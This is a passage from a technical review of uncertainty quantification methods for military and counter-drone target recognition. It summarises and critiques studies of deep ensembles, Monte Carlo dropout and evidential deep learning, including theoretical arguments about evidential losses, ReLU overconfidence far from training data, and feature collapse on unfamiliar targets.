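The most relevant demonstration of deep ensembles is *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems Using Deep Ensembles* (Sahay, Birch and colleagues, 2022). Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-security laboratory, lists the work among its publications. The researchers built a classifier for defending restricted airspace against drones and collected their own camera images in the field. They reported that the ensemble had low uncertainty on ordinary test images and high uncertainty on out-of-distribution (OOD) ones, while still classifying accurately.

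The OOD images, however, were ordinary test images that the researchers had altered to move them away from the training data. This method lets the tester know what each picture shows and compare the same scene before and after the change, so only the alteration can explain a rise in the score. If the alteration resembles haze, a dirty lens or a failing sensor, the result suggests how the score will behave in those conditions.

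A test on altered pictures can't show whether the score rises for a new type of drone. An altered picture of a listed quadcopter still shows a listed quadcopter, and if the ensemble identifies it correctly, a high score is a false alarm. A sharp photograph of an unlisted fixed-wing drone has none of the distortions that raised the score in the test, and the ensemble may well mistake it for a listed type with low uncertainty. Most detectors in the *ImageNet-OOD* experiments had this weakness, though none of them was an ensemble. A more direct test would be to leave one type of drone out of training, then use photographs of it taken with the same cameras and in the same weather as the others.

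Birds pose roughly the same problem for drone detectors as confusers do for radar recognisers. In a companion paper, *Uncertainty Quantification-Based Unmanned Aircraft System Detection using Deep Ensembles* (2022), the same team reported that an ensemble of detectors had low false positive rates on wildlife in images from deployed cameras. Guards who respond to fewer birds will probably pay more attention to the remaining alarms. However, an ensemble can achieve low false positive rates just by classifying better, so this result doesn't establish that the uncertainty score distinguished birds from drones.

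### An aircraft left out of training

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, sponsored a trial under its Assured Autonomy programme with an object that was absent from the network's training data. In *Incorporating Data Uncertainty in Object Tracking Algorithms*, Muthali, Laine and Tomlin (2021) trained a detector on Boeing's images of ground vehicles on runways and held out every example of another aircraft. They installed it on an autonomous Cessna Caravan, which had to track an aircraft that came into view and follow it down the runway. The system succeeded, processing more than five images a second. Muthali and colleagues provided a video as evidence but did not report the number of attempts or failures.

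The trial tested whether the system would treat the aircraft as an obstacle, just like a truck, not whether it would identify the aircraft as unfamiliar. The detector classified each pixel as occupied or empty, and the uncertainty score determined how much influence each pixel had on the tracker. A pixel with a 98 percent probability of being occupied had an uncertainty of 0.04, whatever was occupying it. The best possible result was therefore a confident detection with low uncertainty, whereas flagging requires high uncertainty. The trial is good evidence that a detector can find a new kind of obstacle, but it provides little evidence that the uncertainty score can flag one as unfamiliar.

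The Cessna used a faster single-pass method, but Muthali and colleagues tested MC dropout separately on Waymo's recordings of street traffic. They trained a vehicle detector on images without pedestrians or cyclists, then tracked objects in scenes that contained them. A tracker that used the uncertainty raised a combined accuracy score from 0.058 to 0.074, but the share of objects it missed fell only from 86.4 to 85.5 percent. For scoring, they relabelled the pedestrians and cyclists as vehicles, so this test also measured detection rather than flagging. Dropout may account for only part of the improvement, because the new tracker also replaced a fixed confidence threshold with a random one, which they thought made it less sensitive to small fluctuations in confidence.

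### Tests and proposals from 2025 and 2026

University researchers have recently tried two of the methods on security problems. Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) added MC dropout to a network that classifies landmines and unexploded ordnance lying on the surface. They were concerned that noise and deliberate attacks could make an ordinary network miss a mine. They tested the modified network on simulated data.

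*Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) reports a more demanding comparison, using drone data. Evidential deep learning raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when classifying combined video, sound and radio signals, but in the main classification tests vacuity was no better than predictive entropy at ranking wrong answers above right ones. For individual detections, vacuity scored about 0.96 at ranking errors, mostly because many errors were easy to spot. Among confident detections, it scored 0.82, against 0.87 for the detector's ordinary confidence score. In thermal video, the evidential detector also marked more objects in frames that contained no drone.

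These rankings measure how well a score picks out mistakes (failure detection), not how vacuity would respond to a new type of drone. They still weaken the case for choosing an evidential network for its uncertainty score. Golovchits and colleagues also found that combining the sensors' outputs using Dempster's rule was no better than averaging their probabilities.

Sandia staff want uncertainty scores to count as evidence when authorities certify drone-detection systems. In *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026) suggest that a score above a threshold could trigger human review or a cautious fallback. Their preliminary results, mainly from ensembles, show that a model is less likely to be correct when its uncertainty is high. The paper gives no figures and reports no test on a type of drone left out of training. It also does not settle where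 to set the threshold or whether military and civilian airspace need different ones.

One of their sample requirements is that a "system must maintain uncertainty below 0.3 in specified weather conditions". A recogniser could satisfy it by giving everything a low uncertainty score, including unlisted drones. To cover unfamiliar targets, the requirement would also need to set a minimum share of held-out types that the system must flag and a limit on false flags for listed types.

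Darling and colleagues are also using uncertainty to improve their detector. They find images with high uncertainty, generate similar synthetic images, retrain the detector and measure again. Their software controls the type of drone, the terrain, the light and the weather, so it could also produce the held-out test that the earlier counter-drone study lacked. But this retraining can only fix weaknesses that show up as high uncertainty, so it would miss a new drone that every member of the ensemble confidently mistook for a bird.

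## Mathematical critiques of evidential networks and the replies

Military researchers who promoted evidential networks interpreted high vacuity as a sign that the network lacked knowledge. Since 2022, several groups of mathematicians and machine learning researchers have argued that the training loss does not give vacuity this meaning. Most of their arguments concern the score's behavior on familiar images, so they apply less directly to unfamiliar targets such as the T-62. But they remove the main theoretical reason for trusting the score, so the case for using it has to rest on experiments.

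### What should happen as data accumulate

If epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, it should shrink as relevant data come in and vanish in the limit. Suppose a Bayesian with a flat prior is estimating how often a bent coin lands heads. Each toss adds one to the Dirichlet parameter for heads or tails. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the parameters are 8 and 4, and the vacuity is 2/12, or 0.17. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, it is 2/1,002, or 0.002. The estimate has hardly changed, but the additional data justify much more confidence in it.

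Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, turned this expectation into two requirements. Average uncertainty must never rise as the sample grows, and must at some point fall. With unlimited data, the predicted distribution must converge on the true probability. They asked whether a learner that minimises an evidential loss meets both requirements. They proved their results for coin tossing, where every toss carries information about the same probability, and stated that the results extend easily to more complex settings. Image recognition is harder because the recogniser usually gets only one label per image and has to rely on similar images for more information.

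### A learner that is always certain

Without its penalty term, the evidential loss is an ordinary loss averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. Suppose 70 percent of the tosses were heads and the learner centres its Dirichlet on 0.7. With squared error, the average loss is

0.42 + 0.42 / (S + 1)

where S is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. The loss is 0.458 when S is 10, 0.424 when S is 100 and 0.420 when S is 1,000. More evidence always lowers it, so the best strategy is to claim infinite evidence, whether the 70 percent came from ten tosses or a million. Bengs and colleagues proved that this happens with any convex loss, which includes squared error and the logarithmic loss.

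The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this by increasing the loss when the learner moves away from a flat distribution. But Bayesian inference uses one prior for the whole data set, and the data eventually outweigh it. The evidential loss applies the penalty again for every training example, so the penalty grows as fast as the data do. The learner's uncertainty therefore depends on the penalty's weight, λ, which the developer chooses.

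The learner's output also depends on the coin's bias. If the coin is fair, predicting a probability of 0.5 does little better than predicting one drawn at random. The learner may therefore output a flat distribution even when it has enough data to tell that the coin is fair. Bengs and colleagues interpret such an output as "knowing the prediction does not matter", which is very different from ignorance.

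Their other two theorems concern the size of λ. One states that a large λ stops the learner from ever settling on the true probability, and the other that a small λ leaves it always certain. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found that both proofs wrongly set the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point to zero. For a continuous distribution it is minus infinity, since an even spread over an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which falls without limit as w shrinks. Any positive λ therefore puts an infinite penalty on complete certainty and rules it out, so the theorem about small λ fails. Shen and colleagues also show that the learner never settles on the true probability for any positive λ, which is a stronger form of the theorem about large λ.

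The simulations in the 2022 paper also provide weaker support than they seem to. Bengs and colleagues simulated between 10 and 100,000 tosses and measured the learner's uncertainty on a scale from 0, for certainty, to about 10, for a flat distribution. For a fair coin and a λ of 1, uncertainty fell from 9.6 to 3.2 as the number of tosses grew, as it should. Uncertainty was almost the same, at 8.19, for a λ of 1 with 100 tosses and a λ of 10 with 1,000 tosses. That pattern fits a single penalty for the whole sample, not one per toss, so the simulation seems to have tested a better-behaved loss than the one the paper criticises.

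### What a single label can reveal

Perhaps a cleverer loss would do better. Proper scoring rules reward a model for reporting ordinary probabilities honestly. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for a counterpart for second-order predictions, which are distributions over probabilities, such as a Dirichlet. If a learner believes Q but reports R, its expected loss is

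S(R, Q) = E_{p∼Q} E_{y∼p} [ L(R, y) ]

Here p is a list of class probabilities drawn from the learner's belief, and y is a label drawn from p. If the loss L encouraged honesty, the best report would be R = Q.

Two hypothetical networks show why this is hard. Both receive a hazy image that could show a BTR-70 or a ZIL-131. Network A puts all its probability on the hypothesis that such views show a BTR-70 in exactly half of all cases. Network B splits its probability equally between the hypotheses that such views always show a BTR-70 and that they always show a ZIL-131. Both therefore give the label "BTR-70" a probability of 0.5. Since the loss is computed from a single label, any given report of uncertainty has the same expected loss for A as for B. If the report that matches A's uncertainty is strictly the best one for A, it is also strictly the best one for B, even though it misstates B's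 uncertainty.

The theorem in the 2023 paper covers both classification and regression, and it shows that a second-order loss cannot be proper if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the loss always falls when the average probability of the correct class rises, which encourages overly concentrated distributions. The second is that the loss is sometimes lower for a flatter distribution, even though that distribution gives the correct class less probability. Bengs and colleagues place losses with a penalty like EDL's in the second group. They concede that the two conditions do not cover every possible loss.

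The first part of the theorem appears too strong as worded. Squared error on the average probabilities satisfies its condition, and under that loss an honest report is never worse than a dishonest one. But this loss does not depend on the spread of the distribution, so it gives the learner no reason to report the spread honestly. The example of the two networks still rules out any loss under which an honest report is strictly best for every belief.

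That conclusion depends on each image having a single label. If every image had two independent labels, A would predict that they differ half the time and B that they always match, so a loss could distinguish A from B. Shen and colleagues note that the theorem also does not apply when developers construct a target distribution in some other way and train the network to match it directly. Bengs and colleagues conclude more generally that learning about epistemic uncertainty seems to be "necessarily Bayesian", meaning that it requires a prior, which affects how much uncertainty the learner reports.

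### Two descriptions of the same range estimate

The earlier example of evidential regression estimated a range of γ = 2,000 metres with ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 800. Compare that output with a second one that has the same γ and α:

| | ν | β | Aleatoric standard deviation | Epistemic standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 4 | 800 | 20 m | 10 m |
| Second output | 0.25 | 200 | 10 m | 20 m |

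The two outputs swap the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties but give identical probabilities for the measured range. The part of the loss that measures fit depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν, which is 1,000 for both outputs, so no number of range measurements could favour one over the other.

Only the penalty, |y − γ| × (2ν + α), distinguishes them. It decreases with ν, so wherever the network makes any error, reducing the loss shifts variance from noise to ignorance. If training reached the minimum for a given α, the network would attribute all of its uncertainty to ignorance, making it entirely epistemic.

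Evidential regression nevertheless did well in published tests. Meinert and colleagues (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, attribute this to the way the predicted uncertainties converge during training. Shen and colleagues read their analysis as showing that the success is probably an artefact of optimisation. On this account the method is a heuristic whose estimates may be useful but depend on the path training happens to take and are not determined by the loss. Meinert and colleagues were concerned that people had already recommended the method for medical and other safety-critical uses after simple demonstrations with a single output variable. Their criticism applies to quantities such as range and does not carry over directly to vacuity.

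### Comparison with retraining on fresh samples

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Bengs and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard for judging whether an evidential network's uncertainty is right. A developer would train many ordinary networks, each on a fresh training set of the same size from the same source, and record their predictions for a given image. The spread of those predictions shows how much the answer depends on which training images the developer happened to collect, and an evidential network should predict that spread.

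Jürgens and colleagues call this the reference distribution. It depends on the network, the loss and the training procedure, so they do not claim that it is the only true measure of epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute it for a real problem, because that would require unlimited fresh data, but experimenters can approximate it in a simulation, where they control the data source.

They proved three results about the distance between evidential networks and this reference. Some methods average the class probabilities before computing the loss, which makes many different Dirichlet distributions equally good. For example, parameters of 2, 1 and 1 give the same average probabilities as 200, 100 and 100, but the vacuity is 0.75 for the first set and 0.0075 for the second. Other methods, including EDL, compute the loss before averaging it. For these methods, complete certainty is one of the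 best solutions when there is no penalty, as it was for the coin.

The third result concerns losses with a penalty and is weaker than the paper's overall conclusion. For any source of data, there is some λ and some input for which the network's distribution differs from the reference. This leaves open whether a well-chosen λ could come close. The paper's explanation is more useful than the result itself. The penalty in effect fixes the total epistemic uncertainty across the training set at a level determined by λ, and there is no reason for that level to match the uncertainty due to the limited sample.

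In their classification experiment, Jürgens and colleagues used one input variable, two classes and training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points. They approximated the reference by training on 100 fresh samples. Without a penalty, the EDL-style network showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. With a penalty of λ = 0.01, its uncertainty was wider but still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data, which is where a military user would most want it to be accurate.

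They also trained 40 networks on one data set from different random starting weights. The evidence from the methods that average first varied greatly from run to run. If an army retrained such a recogniser on the same images, its old alarm threshold might no longer work.

### A target that ignores the size of the training set

The most precise of the critiques comes from Shen and colleagues, who worked out exactly what several evidential losses ask a network to output. Start with the logarithmic version of the loss for one image with label y:

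L = E[ −ln π_y ] + λ KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(α₀) )

Here π is a list of class probabilities drawn from the network's Dirichlet distribution, Dir(α), and α₀ is the prior, usually a list of ones. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Dividing the loss by λ does not move its minimum. The first term now has a weight of c = 1/λ.
2. The density of the prior is a product of powers of the class probabilities. Combining it with the first term multiplies this density by π_y to the power c, which is the same as adding c to the prior's parameter for the labelled class. The loss therefore equals, apart from a constant, the KL divergence between Dir(α) and that new Dirichlet.
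3. Similar images can have different labels. If class k is correct with probability ηₖ(x) for an image x, then averaging over the labels adds cηₖ(x) to the parameter for class k.

A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are identical. The best output is therefore

α*(x) = α₀ + c η(x)

The number of training images does not appear in this formula. With ten classes, a flat prior and a c of 100, an image that is certainly a T-72 has a target of 101 for that tank and 1 for each of the other nine classes. An image that is a T-72 with probability 0.7 and a BTR-70 with probability 0.3 has targets of 71 for the T-72, 31 for the BTR-70 and 1 for each of the other eight classes. The parameters add up to 110 in both cases, so the vacuity is 10/110, or about 0.09. It is the same for every image that resembles the training data, whether the developer collected a hundred images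 or a million.

A Bayesian who counted relevant observations would also have a vacuity of 0.09 after a hundred of them, but 0.00001 after a million. The evidential network's vacuity on familiar images stays at 0.09 however many it was trained on, as if the count were always a hundred. The developer sets that count through λ. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the vacuity to 0.5, and lowering it to 0.0001, the default in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, reduces it to 0.001.

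The formula describes the ideal result of training a network that can fit any target, with unlimited data. A real network will miss the target somewhat. But a small training set does not change the target total set by the loss, because the target for each individual labelled image already adds up to K + c, where K is the number of classes.

Researchers had justified the losses that lead to this target in different ways. One version of prior networks sets the target explicitly. The loss for belief matching, a method close to EDL, comes from variational inference, and the loss for posterior networks comes from a general theory of updating beliefs. Shen and colleagues proved that all three losses are equivalent on familiar data.

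### How the original squared-error loss differs

Sensoy and colleagues' original version of EDL uses squared error instead of the logarithmic loss, and its target has no simple formula. Shen and colleagues still include it in their general result, but they write its penalty as if it applied to all the evidence. The original penalty applies only to evidence for the wrong classes, because it first resets the correct class's parameter to one.

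A simpler argument covers this version too. The loss is a sum over training images, and each term depends only on the network's output and the label. For a given kind of image, the average loss is

Σₖ ηₖ(x) L(α, k)

and the output that minimises it depends on the label probabilities and λ, but not on the number of images. The same holds for the regularised loss of Pandey and colleagues and the flexible version by Yoon and Kim, since those are also sums over training images.

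For a clear picture of a T-72 that always has the right label, the original penalty does not apply to evidence for the T-72, and the squared error keeps falling as that evidence grows. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite amount of evidence, and the vacuity that an operator sees depends on when training stopped. For similar hazy images that sometimes show a BTR-70 and sometimes a ZIL-131, each class is wrong some of the time, so the penalty keeps the evidence finite. Vacuity will then tend to be higher for ambiguous views of listed vehicles than for clear ones. This mixes aleatoric uncertainty into a score that is supposed to measure ignorance and may cause false flags.

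### Experiments on sample size and the penalty

Shen and colleagues tested the theory on real images by training several evidential networks on data sets of different sizes. Test accuracy rose as the training set grew, but the networks' epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, stayed almost constant. A developer could not have used that uncertainty to tell whether the recogniser needed more training images.

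Aleatoric uncertainty was no better, since it varied with λ, which appears in the formula for the target. An image whose class is never in doubt should have zero aleatoric uncertainty, but with ten classes the target gives 0.43 when λ is 0.01 and 1.49 when λ is 0.1, on a scale with a maximum of 2.30.

In another experiment, they replaced the loss with a crude substitute that has no Bayesian justification. The substitute is the squared difference between the logarithms of the network's outputs and those of the target parameters. Networks trained this way detected unfamiliar images about as well as the originals did. The theory behind the Dirichlet distribution therefore seems to contribute little to detection, which depends on training that pushes up the total evidence on familiar images.

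### No target for an unfamiliar target

None of this determines the vacuity the network assigns to an image of a T-62. The loss is an average over the training images, so if none of them shows a T-62, the network's output for one can change without affecting the loss. The loss could be at its minimum whether the T-62's vacuity is 1, 0.09 or 0.001. The score depends on how the network generalises from the vehicles it was trained on.

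Shen and colleagues illustrated the problem with points in a plane, drawn from three clusters. Belief matching, which uses neither unfamiliar training examples nor a density model, could not distinguish the clusters from the empty space around them. Methods that used one or the other did better.

The aids were less reliable on real images. Prior networks train on unfamiliar examples, so they have a target for such inputs, but their performance depended on the network's design. Removing batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations during training, improved detection. Shen and colleagues plotted the features of a posterior network and found that its density model gave high uncertainty to regions away from the familiar images, as intended. But the network had placed unfamiliar images in the same region as familiar ones, so the density model could not separate them.

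### An energy score in Dirichlet form

Evidential networks nevertheless detect many kinds of unfamiliar images in benchmarks. Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing them to energy-based detectors, which make no claim to measure epistemic uncertainty. Such a detector computes a score, called the free energy, from the logits of an ordinary classifier:

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of −4.1. Logits of −1, −4 and −5 give an energy of 0.9, although softmax turns both sets into the same probabilities. Developers train the network to give familiar images low energy and, if they have examples of unfamiliar images, to give those high energy.

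If an evidential network obtains its Dirichlet parameters by taking the exponential of the logits, their sum S is the same sum that appears in the energy, so training for a high S on familiar images is the same as training for low energy. With ten classes and a c of 100, the target energy is about −4.7 for familiar images and −2.3 for unfamiliar training examples, whose target is a flat Dirichlet. Shen and colleagues conclude that an evidential network is better understood as an energy-based detector than as a way of measuring uncertainty.

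That reading predicts that a larger gap between the two levels should improve detection, and it did. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with values of λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001 and tested them on four sets of outlying images. Smaller values consistently gave a higher average AUROC. Tuning λ this way adjusts a detector, and the resulting vacuity does not measure the network's knowledge.

This is less damaging for a military user than it sounds, because the user wanted a detector. But it means a buyer should ask for the measured miss rate on vehicle types held out of training, since a claim that the network "knows when it does not know" adds no information beyond that rate.

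### Distilling a hundred networks into one

Shen and colleagues trace the trouble to the use of a single network with fixed weights. Without several plausible models to compare, the data provide no real spread of predictions for the Dirichlet distribution to represent, so the developer has to invent one. Their remedy, bootstrap distillation, creates the spread first:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training images, each containing 80 percent of them.
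2. Train an ordinary classifier on each subset.
3. Give each training image to all 100 classifiers and record their class probabilities.
4. Train one new network to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits those 100 answers.

Once the new network is trained, the developer can discard the 100 classifiers. The network needs only a single pass per image, like any other evidential network. Its training target now depends on the data, because classifiers trained on larger samples agree more closely. When Shen and colleagues increased the amount of training data, the network's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily toward zero.

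They compared it with earlier evidential methods and with two other distilled networks, one of which learned from 100 networks trained from different random starts and the other from 100 dropout passes. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, with mutual information as the score, the AUROC values were:

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | Tiny ImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 0.962 | 0.903 | 0.863 | 0.987 |
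| Belief matching | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.874 | 0.988 |
| Distilled dropout | 0.891 | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.903 |
| Distilled ensemble | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.957 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.896 | 0.982 |

Bootstrap distillation beat belief matching on two of the four sets and lost narrowly on the other two, a small gain for training a hundred extra networks. Shen and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the bootstrap and ensemble versions on CIFAR-100. Using fewer classifiers reduced the computation but also the performance, particularly on CIFAR-100, the harder problem.

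The corrupted images in the last column still show the ten listed classes, so a high AUROC there means the network flags familiar objects in poor-quality images. None of the four sets consists of close lookalikes. The scores were lowest on Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10 more than house numbers or clothing do.

The remedy answers the objection about sample size. The 2023 theorem does not apply to it either, because the network learns from full lists of probabilities rather than single labels. But it does not fix the behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues assume that classifiers trained on different subsets will agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere. If all 100 mistake a T-62 for a T-72, there is no disagreement to pass on. Even if they disagree, the new network is not trained on that disagreement, because step 3 runs the classifiers only on training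 images. Its output for a T-62 therefore still depends on how it generalises.

### When a ranking is enough

The main defence of evidential networks is that flagging requires only a ranking. Vacuity can separate a T-62 from a T-72 as long as the T-62 scores higher, even if the number has no meaning of its own. Jürgens and colleagues agree that detecting out-of-distribution inputs requires only relative uncertainty, which probably explains why evidential methods do well at it. They also suggest that the scores may estimate how densely the training images fill a region of the network's feature space, but say this needs more research.

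The defence largely answers the objections about convergence and the reference distribution. If the network was trained on a million images, a vacuity of 0.09 on every familiar image is an inaccurate measure of its knowledge. It is still convenient for a detector, because when familiar images all have nearly the same score, even a slightly higher score stands out.

It gives no reason to believe the T-62 will rank higher. If vacuity faithfully measured a lack of knowledge, one could argue that it should rise for a vehicle the network had never seen. With only a ranking, the developer has to show that vacuity rises for each kind of unfamiliar target that matters.

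Several proposed military uses also need the uncertainty value itself to be meaningful, not just the ranking. Kaplan's route planner showed a commander an uncertainty of 0.48 for one route, which would be informative only if that value had a clear interpretation. Darling and colleagues' sample requirement that uncertainty stay below 0.3 in specified weather has the same problem. In the ten-class example, a developer could reduce the uncertainty from a failing 0.5 to a passing 0.09 by changing λ from 0.1 to 0.01, without collecting any new images.

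The choice of λ also affects sensor fusion. Suppose a radar network and an infrared network are trained on equal numbers of images, but with those two values of λ. The radar network's vacuity is 0.09 and the infrared network's is 0.5. Dempster's rule treats these numbers as amounts of ignorance, so the radar would dominate the combined result because of the choice of λ rather than any difference between the sensors.

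### Bayesian repairs and tests of the quantity itself

Giving the loss a sound Bayesian basis, another possible reply to the critics, does not remove the fixed target. Belief matching and posterior networks already had Bayesian derivations, and the fixed target applies to them too. The problem is that the loss applies Bayes' rule to each image separately and never adds the observations together. When λ is 1, the target for one labelled image is exactly the posterior after a single observation, so with ten classes vacuity would remain at 10/11, or 0.91, however many T-72s the network had seen.

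A Bayesian reformulation therefore answers the convergence objection only if evidence accumulates across images. One way to achieve this is to put a single prior on the network's weights, but that brings back the calculation that evidential networks were designed to avoid. Another is to reduce λ as the training set grows. Bengs and colleagues objected that the uncertainty would still be controlled externally. It would also fall equally for every class, so a vehicle with 20 training images would have the same target vacuity as one with 20,000.

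Some of the dispute depends on the premise that epistemic uncertainty must shrink with more data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* challenges that premise with a case in which further data from the deployment distribution never reduce the uncertainty. If that case is accepted, constant uncertainty is not always an error. But this is a weak defense of evidential networks, because the critics' examples are ones where more data obviously should help. A thousand tosses of a coin reveal more about it than ten do, so a loss whose best answer is the same for both has a basic flaw.

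Researchers can also test how faithful a score is without relying on theory, as Paplhám and colleagues did with pictures that many people had labelled. The uneven rankings they found fit the defence that a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty can still be a good detector. Repeated labels provide information that a single label lacks, but they are of limited use for unfamiliar targets. If a hundred analysts have to label a T-62 from a list of only the T-72, the BTR-70 and the ZIL-131, they may all choose the T-72, and their agreement would look like certainty.

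## Why ensembles and dropout can stay confident far from the training data

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout already compare several plausible models, as critics of evidential networks recommended. But like evidential networks, these models never train on a T-62, so nothing forces them to give different predictions for one. Common networks can also give near-certain predictions for inputs with extreme values because of how they compute their outputs. When an unfamiliar target looks like a familiar one, the network may discard the details that distinguish them.

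### Confidence along a ray

Most image networks use ReLU in their hidden layers, so for any given image each hidden unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network reduces to one linear formula:

f(x) = Vx + a

Here x is the list of pixel values and f(x) is the list of logits. V and a depend only on which units are on. There are finitely many on-off patterns, and they divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides.

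*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a network's confidence can grow without any evidence to support it. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions and is linear within each one. Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a steadily increasing number moves the image outward along a straight line. The line can't re-enter a convex region it has left, and there are finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one for good. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others keeps growing, so its softmax probability approaches one.

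Suppose there are two classes, and the gap between their logits is twice the distance travelled. The probability of the leading class is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2d))

which is 0.88 at a distance of 1, 0.98 at 2 and 0.99995 at 5. Dividing the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only delays this. With a divisor of 10, the probability reaches 0.99995 at a distance of 50.

The proof covers almost every direction. It requires that no two classes have identical rows in V, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that fails this condition. A more serious limit is that it assumes inputs can grow without bound, whereas pixel values have a maximum.

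Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by increasing factors until a trained network's top probability reached 99.9 percent. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the resulting inputs had pixel values outside the valid range, but when these values were clipped back to it, at least 98.7 percent of the inputs still received more than 95 percent confidence. The effect can therefore occur with pixel values that a real camera could produce, although clipped noise looks more like the output of a faulty sensor than an image of an unfamiliar vehicle.

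They also tried to fix this by training the network to make low-confidence predictions on noise images altered to maximise its confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, the average top probability on such images fell from 1.000 to 0.112, close to the minimum of 0.1. The training did not help the network detect unfamiliar objects that resembled its training images. On photographs from CIFAR-100, the average top probability stayed at 0.764, and the AUROC barely changed, from 0.856 to 0.852.

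### Several networks, each with its own ray

Each ensemble member is a separate ReLU network, and so is each dropout pass, since switching units off leaves a smaller network of the same kind. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the analysis to such collections. It proves that as one input feature grows without limit, every network's class probabilities eventually stop changing. Any score computed from those probabilities must then settle at a fixed value too. The theorem covers the top probability, predictive entropy, the variance of the class probabilities and mutual information.

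Uncertainty can level off at a high value or a low one. Suppose that, far from the training data, each of five ensemble members puts all its probability on one vehicle. If all five predict the T-72, predictive entropy and mutual information are both zero. If three predict the T-72 and two predict the ZIL-131, both scores are 0.67 and stay at that value however much farther the input moves. An alarm threshold of 0.5 would flag every input that splits the members this way. An alarm can therefore still work, even though the theorem rules out uncertainty that keeps rising with distance.

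Ulmer and Cinà nevertheless conclude that these methods cannot reliably detect OOD inputs. They support this further with a toy experiment on points in a plane, arranged in two interlocking crescents. With dropout and an ordinary ensemble, uncertainty was constant over large open areas away from the points. An "anchored" ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ, showed this much less. The experiment illustrates the theorem well, but it can't show how often the members of a real image ensemble agree by mistake.

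### Feature collapse

A photograph of a T-62 has ordinary pixel values, so the theorems about extreme inputs barely apply to it. The greater danger is feature collapse, in which a network gives an unfamiliar object nearly the same internal features as a known class. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) traces the term to van Amersfoort et al. (2020).

The three-vehicle recogniser can pick out the T-72 by its tracks alone, because the BTR-70 and the ZIL-131 run on wheels. A T-62 has five road wheels on each side, while a T-72 has six. But counting them would not help the network classify any training image, so training doesn't reward keeping that detail. If the early layers discard it, the later layers can't recover it.

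Each ensemble member learns its own features, so one might preserve the number of road wheels. But tracks are an easy cue for every member, regardless of its random initialization. Even a member that preserved the wheel count would have only three classes to assign and might still label the vehicle a "T-72".

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the collapse with photographs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a detector that measured distance from the training features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. This small experiment used three classes chosen to expose the problem, but the researchers also examined four networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. For each network, they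 trained a linear classifier on its features to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Even with labelled examples of both, which a deployed detector would not have, the classifier could not separate the harder collections cleanly.

Li and colleagues tested only linear classifiers on the features from one late layer, so their claim that the remaining error is irreducible for any method using those features is somewhat too strong. A curved boundary might separate the images better, and earlier layers might still contain the missing detail.

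Li and colleagues argue more broadly that common detectors measure the wrong thing. An uncertainty score shows whether the network is unsure which listed label to assign, and a feature distance shows whether the internal features are unusual, but neither directly shows whether the object belongs to the training distribution. The network can be uncertain about a familiar BTR-70 in haze and confident about an unfamiliar T-62. Li and colleagues argue that ensembles and larger models do not fix this problem. Paplhám and colleagues' result is consistent with this argument, since the best score for flagging unfamiliar inputs was a ratio of likelihoods that did not involve the model's errors.

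The argument explains why mistakes will occur, but not how many. A score that measures something other than unfamiliarity can still be higher for most unfamiliar objects, and Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks.

### Dropout's built-in randomness

Dropout is a doubtful way to better approximate the Bayesian posterior, which might seem to be the solution if the problem is that too few models disagree. Dropout's distribution stays the same when a developer duplicates the whole data set, and in a test with ten weights it gave the true function a probability of zero.

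Le Folgoc and colleagues interpret dropout differently. In their view, training finds a single best setting of the weights, as it would without dropout. Dropout then switches units on and off at random, following a distribution that is chosen in advance and that the data never update. If the probability of keeping a unit is one, every pass is identical and the disagreement is zero. If the probability is zero, all the weights become zero. Between these extremes, the developer's choice of probability helps determine how much the passes differ.

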